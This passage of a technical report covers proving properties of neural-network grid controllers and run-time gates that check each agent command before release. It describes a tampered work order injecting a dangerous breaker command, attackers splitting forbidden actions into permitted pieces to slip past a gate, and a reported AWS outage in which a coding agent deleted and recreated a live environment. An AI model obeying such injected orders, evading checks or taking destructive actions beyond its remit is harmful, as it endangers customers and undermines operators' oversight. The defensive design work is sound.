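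| 300 nodes | 474.5 MW | 3,658.5 MW | 692.7 MW | 3,449.3 MW |

Across the grids, the proven worst case was on average 6.7 times the worst violation in the data. On the 118-node grid, a generator could exceed its limit by almost a quarter of the grid's total load. On the 57-node grid, however, the method proved that no load pattern in the region could overload a line. Sampling could not have proved this, even if no sample showed an overload.

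Random samples missed the worst cases because the worst cases lay at the edges of the region. The 118-node grid has 99 loads, and a random sample almost never has many of them at their extremes at once. In about half of the networks, the worst generator violation occurred at the one generator that must make up any difference between predicted supply and demand.

The calculation took about five minutes on a laptop, so engineers could repeat the proof each time they retrain the network. It was fast partly because Venzke and colleagues fixed the state of any neuron that was always on, or always off, in the 100,000 samples. They did not prove that these neurons stay in that state for inputs outside the samples, so strictly speaking the guarantee depends on that assumption. When they tried the harder problem of calculating how far the network's answer could be from the best one, the solver did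 not finish within three hours on the two largest grids.

A proof based on the DC approximation can't cover voltage problems. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) uses the full AC equations, on grids of up to 793 nodes and with neural networks of up to three layers of 250 neurons. Training commonly discourages violations by penalising those that occur at the sampled loads. Giraud and colleagues also used a fast bounding method during training to calculate a ceiling on the violation over the whole region, and penalised that ceiling.

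On the 793-node grid, this reduced the proven upper bound on voltage violations from 53 times the nominal voltage to 0.35 times. The first figure is physically absurd and mostly reflects how loose the bounds were for the ordinary network. The second is still large, since operators typically allow deviations of about 5 or 10 percent, and Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that it may need to be lower. On the 57-node grid, they proved that no line could exceed its limit.

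The paper reports that it verified all operating limits for these large networks, meaning that it computed a guaranteed upper bound on each kind of violation. Most of these bounds were above zero. The new training also made some results worse. In the test samples for the 793-node grid, the worst voltage violation rose from 0.01 to 0.05 times the nominal voltage, and the predicted power matched the demand at individual loads less closely. The true worst-case voltage violation for the new network lies between 0.05 and 0.35 times the nominal voltage.

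### How far the methods scale

The annual competition for neural network verification tools attracted 8 teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) and 11 in 2026. One of its benchmarks uses networks that solve AC optimal power flow, with up to 680,000 parameters (the numbers set during training). In 2026 the best tool proved or disproved 68 of 69 claims about these networks. It also proved all 18 claims about an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

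These results are less general than the parameter counts suggest. The power-flow claims cover limited changes around a load pattern with a known good solution, and they allow a set amount of violation. Some of the image claims let only a single pixel change. When X is small, most neurons stay either on or off throughout it, so the verifier has few cases to split, even in a huge network. The best tool decided only 38 of 60 claims about much smaller image classifiers, although the organisers had chosen the claims to include many hard cases. The size of X therefore matters at least as much as the size of f, and an operator who wants a guarantee for a whole summer needs a large X.

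The tools can also be wrong. On the main benchmarks in 2026, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the overall winner, which did so once. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such errors, although its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", which usually means that an AI model wrote most of the code. Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal of requiring each tool to produce a proof that another program can check. This would be valuable for infrastructure because a utility would need to trust only the checking program.

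Rounding causes another gap. Many verification methods treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds its results. An output that the proof places just within a limit may therefore violate that limit in operation. Engineers can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit than the one they need.

### From one decision to a closed loop

All these proofs concern a single decision, but a claim about an afternoon of operation has to cover a long sequence of them, each affecting the next. If x(t) is the state of the plant at step t and g is a model of how the plant responds, the loop is

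x(t + 1) = g(x(t), f(x(t)))

Reachability analysis begins with a set containing every possible starting state. It calculates a set containing every state the plant could be in one step later, then repeats the calculation from that set. If all the sets up to step 100 lie within the safe set, the loop is safe for 100 steps.

Loose bounds get looser with each step. Suppose x is the deviation of a voltage from its nominal value, and the controller always corrects half of it, so that f(x) = −x/2 and the next deviation is x + f(x) = x/2. If the deviation starts between −1 and 1 percent, it is at most 0.001 percent after ten steps. But interval bounds don't account for how the correction depends on the deviation. Adding a deviation of up to 1 percent to a correction of up to 0.5 percent gives a bound of 1.5 percent on the next deviation. After ten steps the bound has grown to about 58 percent, so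 the analysis can't show that the controller works.

Better methods preserve the link between the state and the action. One competition benchmark involves a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. It comes from research that replaces the controller with a set of linear formulas plus an error margin, and a verifier must confirm that the network stays within that margin. To avoid reasoning about every possible image, the researchers placed an image-generating network in front of the controller, so the inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two variables for changes in the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 claims. The proofs hold only for images that the generator can produce, which might not include a real runway in heavy rain.

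Engineers can also look for a set of states that the loop never leaves once it enters. In the voltage example, every deviation between −1 and 1 percent leads to one between −0.5 and 0.5 percent at the next step, so a proof about one step covers all later steps. To show that the plant also settles down, engineers can look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that decreases at every step until the plant comes to rest.

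Verifiers can check such arguments for small systems. In a 2026 benchmark drawn from nine control tasks, three tools settled all 12 claims that a proposed safe set has this property for all states within given bounds. Two tools also settled 80 claims about the stability of a simulated quadrotor drone. But the control tasks had only two to six state variables, while a transmission grid has hundreds of voltages. The researchers also replaced the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them, which made the problem easier for the tools.

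Every closed-loop proof depends on g, the model of the system the controller acts on. If g leaves out a delayed measurement, a protection relay or an operator who intervenes, the proof applies to a different loop from the one in operation.

### Designing a controller for proof

Engineers can make a proof much easier by planning for it before they train the controller, for example when they choose what the network outputs. Giraud and colleagues compared a network that predicts generator settings with one that predicts the voltage at every node. The settings network needs a separate power-flow program to work out the line flows. Their bounding method cannot handle this program, which repeats its calculation until the answer settles, so they could verify only generator limits for that network. With the voltage network, they could check every limit using direct formulas. But the voltage network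 was larger and its bounds were looser. Even for very small input regions, its proven violations remained substantial, while those of the settings network mostly disappeared.

Smaller and sparser networks are also easier to verify. Venzke and colleagues set 80 percent of the weights to zero during training, and Giraud and colleagues set half to zero. Making a network larger can reduce what engineers can prove about it. In one comparison that Ladner and colleagues report, a wider image classifier was slightly more accurate than a narrower one (85.4 percent against 83.5 percent). But the verifier could guarantee a correct answer under small changes to the image for only 60.3 percent of images with the wider classifier, compared with 66.0 percent with the narrower one, partly because it ran out of time more than twice as often on the wider one.

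Since the worst cases lie at the edges of the region, engineers can train a network on a wider region than they use it in. When Venzke and colleagues kept the same networks but trimmed each load's range by 8 percentage points at both ends, the proven worst cases on three grids fell below 20 percent of their original values. This approach requires either a narrower operating domain or more training data. Changing the training objective also helps, even without bounds in the training loop. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021) found that penalising generator violations during training cut the proven worst case by at least 25 percent.

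A more radical choice is to replace the neural network with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action. For example, one branch might raise generator 2 if the voltage at node 7 is below 0.97 and line 3 is in service. Each branch covers a box-shaped region of inputs and always gives the same action. A tree with 200 branches has 200 cases to check for a single decision, while a network with 200 undecided neurons could have 2²⁰⁰. The cases still multiply over several steps of a closed loop, but there are far fewer to start with.

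Learning a good decision tree directly is difficult, so VIPER, the method in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), trains one to imitate a neural network that has already learned the task. The current tree controls the simulated plant while VIPER records the states it reaches. The network then supplies the action it would have taken in each state. VIPER adds these examples to its training data, trains a new tree, and repeats the process. At the end, it keeps the best tree. Training on the states the tree reaches matters because a small error can lead it into situations the network would never have reached.

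VIPER also gives more weight to states where a wrong action is costly:

weight(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Here V(s) is the network's estimate of future reward from state s, and Q(s, a) is its estimate if action a is taken first. The weight is close to zero when every switching action is about equally good, because a wrong choice by the tree then makes little difference. It is large when one of the actions would black out a town.

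*MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents that act together. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that VIPER's trees can grow too deep for a person to follow, and that the method works only when the agent chooses from a list of separate actions. It therefore suits an agent that switches power lines on or off, but not one that can set a generator to any value between 0 and 400 megawatts.

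The 2019 voltage agent that used only two sets of generator settings could probably have been replaced by a very small decision tree, and a reviewer would have noticed how little it had learned. A proof about the tree protects the plant only if the tree is the controller in service. If the tree merely explains a neural network that still controls the plant, the proof doesn't guarantee what the network will do.

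### Why language models are out of reach

No comparable proof exists for a large language model, partly because of its size and partly because transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The competition does include a transformer benchmark, but its designers deliberately made the networks shallow and narrow because of those operations. These networks have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, while large language models have billions and sometimes far more. Ladner and colleagues cite early work on bounding methods for large GPT models.

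The larger obstacle is writing down X and Y. For a power network, X is a range of loads. For an agent that reads maintenance requests, X would have to contain every request a contractor might write, including malicious ones, and Y would have to contain every acceptable reply. Using a small range around each word doesn't help, because a small edit, such as changing "open" to "close", can reverse the meaning of a command.

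Another competition benchmark shows how much researchers have to simplify language before they can prove anything about it. Its two tasks are recognising when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human and recognising risky medical questions. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers then draw a box around the numbers for a sentence and its paraphrases. Each claim to be checked is that a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons gives the right answer everywhere in a box. The best tools determined whether each of the 1,080 claims was true, and 662 were false. Even where a claim is true, the proof covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produced the numbers, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

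An agent also writes its answer one word at a time, and before each word it reads what it has written so far and the results of its tool calls. This makes it a closed loop of perhaps thousands of steps, with random choices and no simple equation for g. Any such proof would also need the model's weights, which an operator usually can't see when a supplier hosts the model. Engineers who want a guarantee about a language-model agent therefore have to prove properties of something smaller, such as the gate.

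## Checking each action before it is carried out

An agent has to find a good action among thousands, but the gate that checks it only has to predict what one proposed action would do and compare the result with the limits. The calculation is the same whether the proposal comes from a decision tree, a neural network or a language model. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that verifying such a check doesn't get harder as the controller behind it grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the work when they change that controller. This is a large advantage when a supplier retrains its agent every few months.

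### A simple controller in reserve

The design grew out of a problem with upgrades. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes factories that kept outdated control software because changing it was too risky. In one anecdote, researchers found settings that improved a plant's yield, but the line manager would not install them because the technician who wrote the control program had left and the last attempt to modify it had shut down the whole process. Running three copies of a program and following the majority did not solve the problem. If engineers upgraded one copy, the two old ones outvoted it, and if they upgraded two, a bug in the new version could bring down the system.

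The Simplex architecture runs a complex new controller beside a simple one that engineers already trust. The complex controller stays in charge while the plant remains in its normal operating states, and the simple one takes over if the plant leaves them. A band of hazardous states between the normal states and those that cause damage or injury serves as a safety margin. The new controller communicates with the rest of the system only through the simple controller's unit. That unit can also have priority on the processor, so a new program stuck in a loop can't block it.

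Sha and colleagues demonstrated the design with a computer that balanced a rod upright. They invited audience members to insert any bug into the control program while it ran, and report that its performance could improve but not degrade.

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) generalised the idea, according to Crenshaw (2008), into a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. For example, a fast, complicated sorting program may contain bugs, but a few lines of code can confirm that its output has the same items in the right order. If the check fails, a slow program that engineers have proved correct sorts the list again. The check can come after the sorting because a wrongly sorted list does no harm while it waits, but opening a breaker wrongly may do harm at once, so a gate in a power grid has to predict the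 result of a command before the breaker receives it.

### How far ahead the check must look

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system had to act while the aircraft was still thousands of feet up, because a few seconds later no manoeuvre could have saved it.

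A state can therefore respect every limit and still be hopeless. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet. A state is recoverable if some available control can keep every limit satisfied from then on. For a car at distance d from the wall, with speed v and maximum braking a, this means

v² ≤ 2ad

A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. A gate that checked only for contact with a wall would let the car keep driving when it was 24 metres away, too close to stop in time.

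Engineers can calculate the recoverable states in advance, as in this formula, but for complicated systems the calculation may be intractable or find only a small part of those states. Alternatively, the gate can simulate the fallback controller from the predicted state and check that the system reaches a known safe condition, such as a parked car or an aircraft circling at a safe height. This method is easier to adapt when the plant changes, but its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they run. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace an advance proof of the fallback controller. In one of its case studies, neural networks prevented collisions among groups of F-16s, although they occasionally issued unsafe commands.

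A power grid must keep supplying customers whatever happens to the agent. It cannot stop safely the way a car can park, so its fallback has to be another way of running the grid.

### Shields and barrier functions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied this kind of look-ahead to learning agents. Its example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and customers draw off 0 to 1 litres per second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

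Suppose the tank holds 95 litres, its level must stay below 100, and the agent proposes to open the valve. A check of only the next second would approve this, because the tank would then hold at most 97 litres. But the valve has to stay open for two more seconds, and the level could reach 101. The component that Alshiekh and colleagues call a shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second could raise the level from 93 to 99. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve can reopen.

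Computing the shield means treating control as a game against the environment, which can make any move that a rough model of the plant allows. The shield forbids an action only if it could lead to a state from which the environment can force a violation. For the tank, the game has 602 states. The shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. An agent trained with a shield that replaces its unsafe choices may never learn to avoid them, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

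Shields suit on-or-off decisions. For quantities that vary smoothly, such as a generator's output, engineers can use a control barrier function. Let h(x) be positive when the plant is inside its limits, zero at the edge and negative outside. If the state x changes at the rate f(x) + B(x)u, where u is the control input, then h is a control barrier function if every state satisfies

max over allowed u of ∇h(x)ᵀ(f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

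The expression on the left is the rate at which h changes under the most favourable input. On the right, α is an increasing function that equals zero when h does. The condition lets h fall quickly far from the edge, more slowly close to it, and not at all at the edge itself. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) sets out the filter that usually goes with this condition. At each moment, the filter looks for the input closest to the agent's that still meets the condition:

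minimise ‖u − u_agent‖² subject to ∇h(x)ᵀ(f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −α·h(x)

Here α is a fixed positive number. A plant that starts within its limits then stays there, as long as the model of the plant is right.

Suppose an adjustable valve controls the tank's net inflow, u, in litres per second, and h = 100 − x is the room left in the tank. With α = 0.1, the condition becomes u ≤ 0.1 × (100 − x). The agent may add up to 5 litres per second when the tank is half full, but only 1 at 90 litres and nothing at 100. If it asks for 3 litres per second at 90 litres, the filter reduces this to 1. The agent gets part of what it proposed, which isn't possible with a breaker that is either open or closed.

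Disturbances weaken the safety guarantee. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed plant stays within a set somewhat larger than the intended one. Engineers who expect disturbances therefore need to place the boundary defined by h some distance inside the real limit.

### A gate for language-model agents

Researchers have now applied the design to language models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a Simplex-style loop for systems that contain large pretrained models. The loop is meant to restrict what the learned controller may do rather than to verify the controller completely.

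In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) built and tested a gate that calculates the physical consequences of each power-grid command before it is carried out. Four of the earlier language-model agents in Rafy's comparison could execute grid actions. Three had no reported gate of this kind, and the fourth relied on a test environment run by a language model.

Rafy gives the example of a tampered work order that tells an agent to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. Under TwinGridShield, the agent can't contact the breaker because it has no credentials for the equipment. It can only propose one of four commands: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect a fraction of the demand at a node, or do nothing. The gate first checks that the command is well formed, which means that any line it names exists and any numbers are in the permitted range. An order to open a real line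 passes this check even if opening that line would be dangerous.

The gate then takes a read-only copy of the current state estimate, applies the command to it and runs a DC power flow. (Rafy calls this network model a digital twin, although in the study it represented a standard test network rather than a live grid.) Next, it checks that the network remains connected, that lines and generators are within their limits, and that the disconnected demand stays below set budgets, with a separate budget for critical customers. If S is the set of states that pass all these checks and f̂ is the model's prediction, the rule is

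release command a in state x only if a is well formed and f̂(x, a) ∈ S

Otherwise the gate sends nothing to the equipment. It lists the limits the command would have broken and refers the case to a person or a separately certified controller.

Every decision also goes into a log. The entry for decision t contains a digest, a short code computed from the record of that decision and the previous digest:

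hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, rₜ)

Changing an old record changes its digest and every later one, so an investigator can detect the change by comparing the chain with a digest stored somewhere safe. Without that stored digest, someone who controlled the whole log could hide the change by recomputing the digests from that record onward.

Rafy proves that no released command takes the network outside S under three assumptions:

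1. Every request to the equipment passes through the gate.
2. The equipment carries out only the commands that the gate releases.
3. The model predicts exactly the quantities that the limits concern.

The proof is short. The gate releases a command only if the predicted state lies in S, and the third assumption ensures that the prediction is correct. Engineers can test the first two assumptions by trying to bypass the gate. The third is never exactly true of a real network. Even if it held exactly, the guarantee would cover only the limits somebody has encoded, and a DC model can't represent voltage limits.

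### The 14-node study

Rafy tested the gate on a standard network of 14 nodes, 5 generators and 20 lines. A random generator produced the proposals instead of a language model. In 500 trials that represented an attack, Rafy set it to choose an unsafe action 84 percent of the time, and it did so 421 times. In another 500 ordinary trials, the setting was 6 percent. Four checks received the same proposals:

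| Check before release | Unsafe actions released in the 500 attack trials |
|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Command format only | 421 |
| Filter for suspicious text | 210 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 |

TwinGridShield also released every safe proposal. A typical check took 0.18 milliseconds, though full AC calculations for a large grid would take longer.

Rafy chose the rate, so the count of 421 doesn't show how easily an attacker can mislead a language model. The zero is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the study used the same DC model, readings and limits to label actions as unsafe and to run the gate. A correctly programmed gate would therefore reject every action labelled unsafe and no others. As Rafy acknowledges, the result shows that the software follows its own rule. The text filter's failures were also built into the design, since two of the four simulated styles of attack contained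 none of the phrases that the filter looked for.

The comparison does show how filtering text differs from checking consequences. An attacker can reword an instruction indefinitely, but every wording that leads to the same command produces the same power flow.

In a more informative experiment, Rafy gave the gate a model that no longer matched the simulated network. In one version the true demand at each node differed at random from the reading, and in the other the true rating of every line was lower than the rating in the model. The table shows what share of unsafe actions the gate accepted:

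| Maximum demand error, or shortfall in ratings | With demand errors | With ratings too high in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Errors in demand had less effect than errors in the ratings. Some demand errors were too high and others too low, so they partly cancelled out along the lines, while the rating errors were all in the same direction. The percentages depend on this small network and on ratings that Rafy invented for the experiment, usually 35 percent above each line's normal flow. An operator would have to repeat the study with its own network and equipment data.

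### Margins and rejected safe actions

Suppose two identical lines run side by side, each rated at 100 megawatts, and together they carry 90. The agent proposes to open one. The gate predicts that the other will carry all 90 megawatts, which is below 100, and releases the command. But if that line's true rating is 80 megawatts, perhaps because its equipment is worn or hot, still air is cooling it poorly, the command overloads it by 10 megawatts. The power-flow calculation was correct, but the gate compared its result with the wrong limit.

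An operator who suspects that ratings may be up to 20 percent too high can make the gate use 80 megawatts instead. This prevents the overload, but it has a price when the rating was right all along:

| Limit used by the gate | If the true rating is 100 MW | If the true rating is 80 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | Releases a safe action | Releases an overload |
| 80 MW | Rejects a safe action | Rejects an overload |

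Rafy's gate rejected no safe actions in any of the mismatch tests, but it had no margin. When the ratings in the model are too high, a gate without a margin cannot reject a safe action, because any flow that exceeds the modelled rating also exceeds the lower true one. With a margin, the operator has to decide how many safe actions to give up for each unsafe one prevented. A margin sized for ordinary errors also offers little protection if a fault or an attacker feeds large errors to both the agent and the gate.

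A better requirement can help more than a wider margin. Once one of the two lines is open, losing the other cuts off all 90 megawatts, so a gate that also checked the N-1 condition would reject the command whatever the rating was. TwinGridShield checks only N-0, and Rafy leaves N-1 for future work.

Rejections can also be a problem in an emergency. Suppose a line is already at 130 percent of its rating and the agent proposes an action that would bring it down to 110 percent. The predicted state is still outside S, so a gate that follows Rafy's rule exactly would block the action and call for a person. Designers can add a separate rule for this case, such as requiring that an action reduce the worst overload without creating a new one, but they need to verify that rule too.

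A barrier function's safety condition can conflict with what the equipment can do. If a nearly full tank receives water from upstream faster than its drain can remove it, no valve setting satisfies the condition, and the filter cannot return an action. For linear systems with certain kinds of limits, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find the states in which a permitted input exists.

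A filter can also create new resting points or endless cycles, a problem that *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses. As the agent keeps pushing the plant towards a target and the filter keeps correcting the agent's actions, the plant can stay within its limits but come to rest away from the target, leaving the task unfinished.

### Harmful sequences of approved actions

The water tank example showed that a check of the next step can miss a danger two seconds later. In a grid, the delay may be hours. Suppose four identical lines, each rated at 50 megawatts, together carry 90 megawatts in the afternoon. The agent proposes to open one line for maintenance and then a second. The load on each remaining line rises to 30 megawatts after the first command and 45 after the second, so both commands pass an N-0 check. In the evening, demand rises to 110 megawatts, and the two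 remaining lines carry 55 each. If maintenance crews need an hour to restore a line, they would have to start at least an hour before the overload to prevent it.

An attacker can also split a forbidden action into permitted pieces. If a gate lets each command disconnect up to 10 percent of a town's current demand, seven commands in a row can disconnect more than half of it. This case is easy to fix because the gate can count what is already disconnected. Rafy did not test sequences of commands, whether accidental or malicious.

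More general remedies make the gate more complex. It can test each action against the evening forecast as well as the present state, but its decisions then depend on the forecast. It can also use a shield that plans for every possible continuation, but the number of states to cover can grow quickly. One tank took 602 states, and twenty breakers have about a million combinations of positions, even before demand is included. At some point the gate is no longer simple enough to verify easily. Limiting the number of switching actions per hour is cruder, but it gives people time to notice a harmful pattern.

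### Permissions, reversible steps and fallback

Checks protect equipment only if the agent cannot bypass them. Rojas and colleagues distinguish tools that read information, such as weather forecasts or event logs, from tools that change something, such as by sending a control command or a market bid. They recommend requiring simulation, rule checks or human approval before an agent uses the second kind. An agent that drafts maintenance plans may need to read the state of every breaker in a region without needing permission to operate any of them.

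A reported outage at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, involved an agent with broader permissions than this principle would allow. Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, reports that in mid-December 2025 engineers let an internal coding agent called Kiro change a system without human intervention. According to four people familiar with the matter, the agent decided to delete and recreate the environment of a service that shows customers their cloud costs. The outage lasted 13 hours and affected parts of mainland China. It did not affect computing, storage or databases, according to Geo News' *Behind Amazon's service outages*.

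Amazon replied that "it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved" and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It attributed the outage to access controls that gave the engineer broader permissions than expected. Geo News adds that the engineer's role allowed changes without further approval. Both articles are second-hand, and they disagree about which Amazon tool was involved in an earlier outage. Even if Amazon is right, the case supports narrow permissions. An agent that works with an engineer's credentials can do whatever those credentials allow, so withholding permission to delete a live environment prevents the agent from deleting one. Amazon says it has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review.

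A designer can require stricter approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a computing environment. Opening a breaker can usually be reversed within minutes, but if the breaker supplies a hospital, the consequences of the power loss may be irreversible.

Simplex used the same cautious approach for software upgrades. The new controller first receives live data while engineers monitor its output without using it. Once the output has settled, the system turns the old controller off and the new one on. If the system switches several controllers at once and one switch fails, it can automatically return to the old ones. An operator could introduce a retrained agent the same way, letting it propose actions for weeks before any of them takes effect.

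When the gate rejects a proposal, the plant still needs a fallback. Doing nothing is often good enough if the agent suggests ways to save money, because the network continues as it was. But if the agent regulates voltage every few seconds, doing nothing could itself cause a violation, so a conventional controller has to be ready to take over. Designers must also decide when the agent gets control back. Hobbs and colleagues describe systems that return control as soon as the plant is safe again and others that keep the fallback in charge until a set condition is met. The first kind interrupts the agent less, but may switch back and forth if the agent repeats the same mistake.

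DeepMind's controller for cooling Google's data centres, which the company described in 2018, was an early industrial system that combined several of these choices. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and the system selected settings that met a list of safety constraints. The data centre's own control system then checked those settings against a second set of constraints before applying them. Operators could switch from AI control back to the conventional rules at any time. DeepMind also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, and accepted smaller energy savings as a result.

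### Numbers from trusted solvers

A gate on commands doesn't cover an agent that only gives advice, because the operator acts on the numbers in its answer. Solver-grounded design, proposed by Rojas and colleagues, addresses this case by letting the system report a number only if a trusted solver calculated it and it has passed an explicit check.

One part of the check tests whether the result is physically possible, for example whether supply matches demand and every voltage is within its limits. The other compares each number in the agent's answer with the number the solver returned, since a model can run the right calculation and then miscopy the result. Each comparison has a set tolerance. If any comparison fails, the system reports the failure instead of an estimate.

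One of their examples shows why reading the answer carefully is not enough. A language model asked to add up three electrical loads correctly gave 900 watts of active power, which does useful work, and 913.2 volt-amperes of apparent power, which determines how much current the wires carry. But it gave 100 for the reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing work. The three quantities form a right-angled triangle, so the reactive power had to be √(913.2² − 900²), or about 155. The wrong number appeared in the same format as the correct ones. In their 20-day electric-car charging test, the agent that called an optimiser never broke a hard limit, while the model working alone exceeded the site's 50-kilowatt cap.

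Rojas and colleagues acknowledge that the rule has limits. A trusted solver can start from wrong inputs, and its users still have to check whether it converged. For some quantities, such as tomorrow's wind, no such solver exists because they can't be calculated from the laws of circuits. An agent that forecasts wind power should therefore report its past errors and its uncertainty instead of presenting the forecast as verified.

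### How good the agent still has to be

Hobbs and colleagues caution that a run-time check should add to confidence in a controller, not replace it. Arithmetic supports them, because the rate at which unsafe actions get through is the rate at which the agent proposes them multiplied by the share that the gate misses. Rafy measured that share at 5.63 percent with demand errors of up to 20 percent. At that share, if an agent proposes an unsafe action once in 1,000 decisions, about one decision in 18,000 ends in an unsafe release. If it proposes unsafe actions as often as Rafy's simulated attacker, about one in 21 does.

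The share of unsafe actions that the gate misses may also depend on the agent. An agent that minimises cost tends to load lines close to their modelled ratings, where a small error in the model can lead the gate to approve an action that overloads a line. Two agents that propose unsafe actions at the same rate could therefore have very different accident rates behind the same gate, so operators need to test the agent and the gate together.

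## When the agent and its checker rely on the same wrong data

A gate usually checks the agent's proposal using the same state estimate the agent used. If a faulty meter makes a line look lightly loaded, the agent may propose to send more power down it. The gate adds the extra power to the same wrong reading and approves the proposal. Both programs have calculated correctly, but their agreement doesn't confirm that the line can carry the extra power, because both relied on the same reading. An operator who sees them agree may still take it as confirmation.

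In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) uses the term "shared-evidence failure" for cases where the agent and its checker rely on the same wrong measurements or records, so the checker approves an action that breaks a limit in the real network. The remedy is to check the action against independent evidence, meaning data whose source does not depend on the data the agent used. Another copy of a reading from the same database is not independent, however many programs check it.

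### Failures with a common cause

Safety engineers call the general problem common-cause failure. Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps, and each fails to start 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together 1 time in 10,000. But if both depend on a power supply that fails 1 time in 1,000, they fail together about 11 times in 10,000. Adding a third pump on the same supply would only reduce that to about 10 times in 10,000.

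British air traffic control had a failure of this kind on 28 August 2023. According to BTW Media, the system NATS uses to process flight plans stopped when it received a valid but unusual plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan contained two places with the same code, DVL, which About Manchester identifies as Devil's Lake and Deauville. The backup system was in a separate location with its own power and data feeds, but it ran the same software. It received the same plan and failed within about 20 seconds. Controllers kept the aircraft safe, but the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

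The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* requires applicants to show that they have identified and addressed the common-cause failures that their digital control systems are vulnerable to.

Data shared by the agent and its gate are a common point of failure, like a shared power supply. Suppose a gate misses 1 unsafe action in 1,000 when its data are right, and that in 1 case in 100 the data hide the danger completely. The gate then misses about 11 unsafe actions in 1,000, and better software could prevent only one of those misses.

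### Programs that repeat each other's mistakes

Engineers once hoped that separately written versions of a program would not fail for the same reasons. Some railways and aircraft used pairs of such programs in the 1980s. On a Swedish railway, for example, the signals turned red if two programs disagreed. This was sensible, because a disagreement proves that at least one program is wrong. Relying on the programs when they agree also requires assuming that they seldom make the same mistake.

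Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, the experiment mentioned earlier with 27 versions of one program. Students at two universities worked separately from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment and then ran on a million more. Twenty-three of the 27 gave correct results in more than 99.9 percent of the tests, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would predict only about 126 such tests.

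Some parts of the problem seem to have been hard for everyone. The programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student handled only one of these cases. Programs from different universities also shared failures, and a common teacher can't explain those. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from a single, fairly small program, and that it showed only that separate versions might be less reliable together than the theory predicted, not that they were useless.

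AI coding tools have made separate versions of a program easy to produce. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents from several companies in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many made the same geometrical error, drawing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

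Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, more than half of the original average came from one very poor program, which any two others could outvote. In a larger study of short programming problems, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), voting achieved less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than a third when one model had written all the versions.

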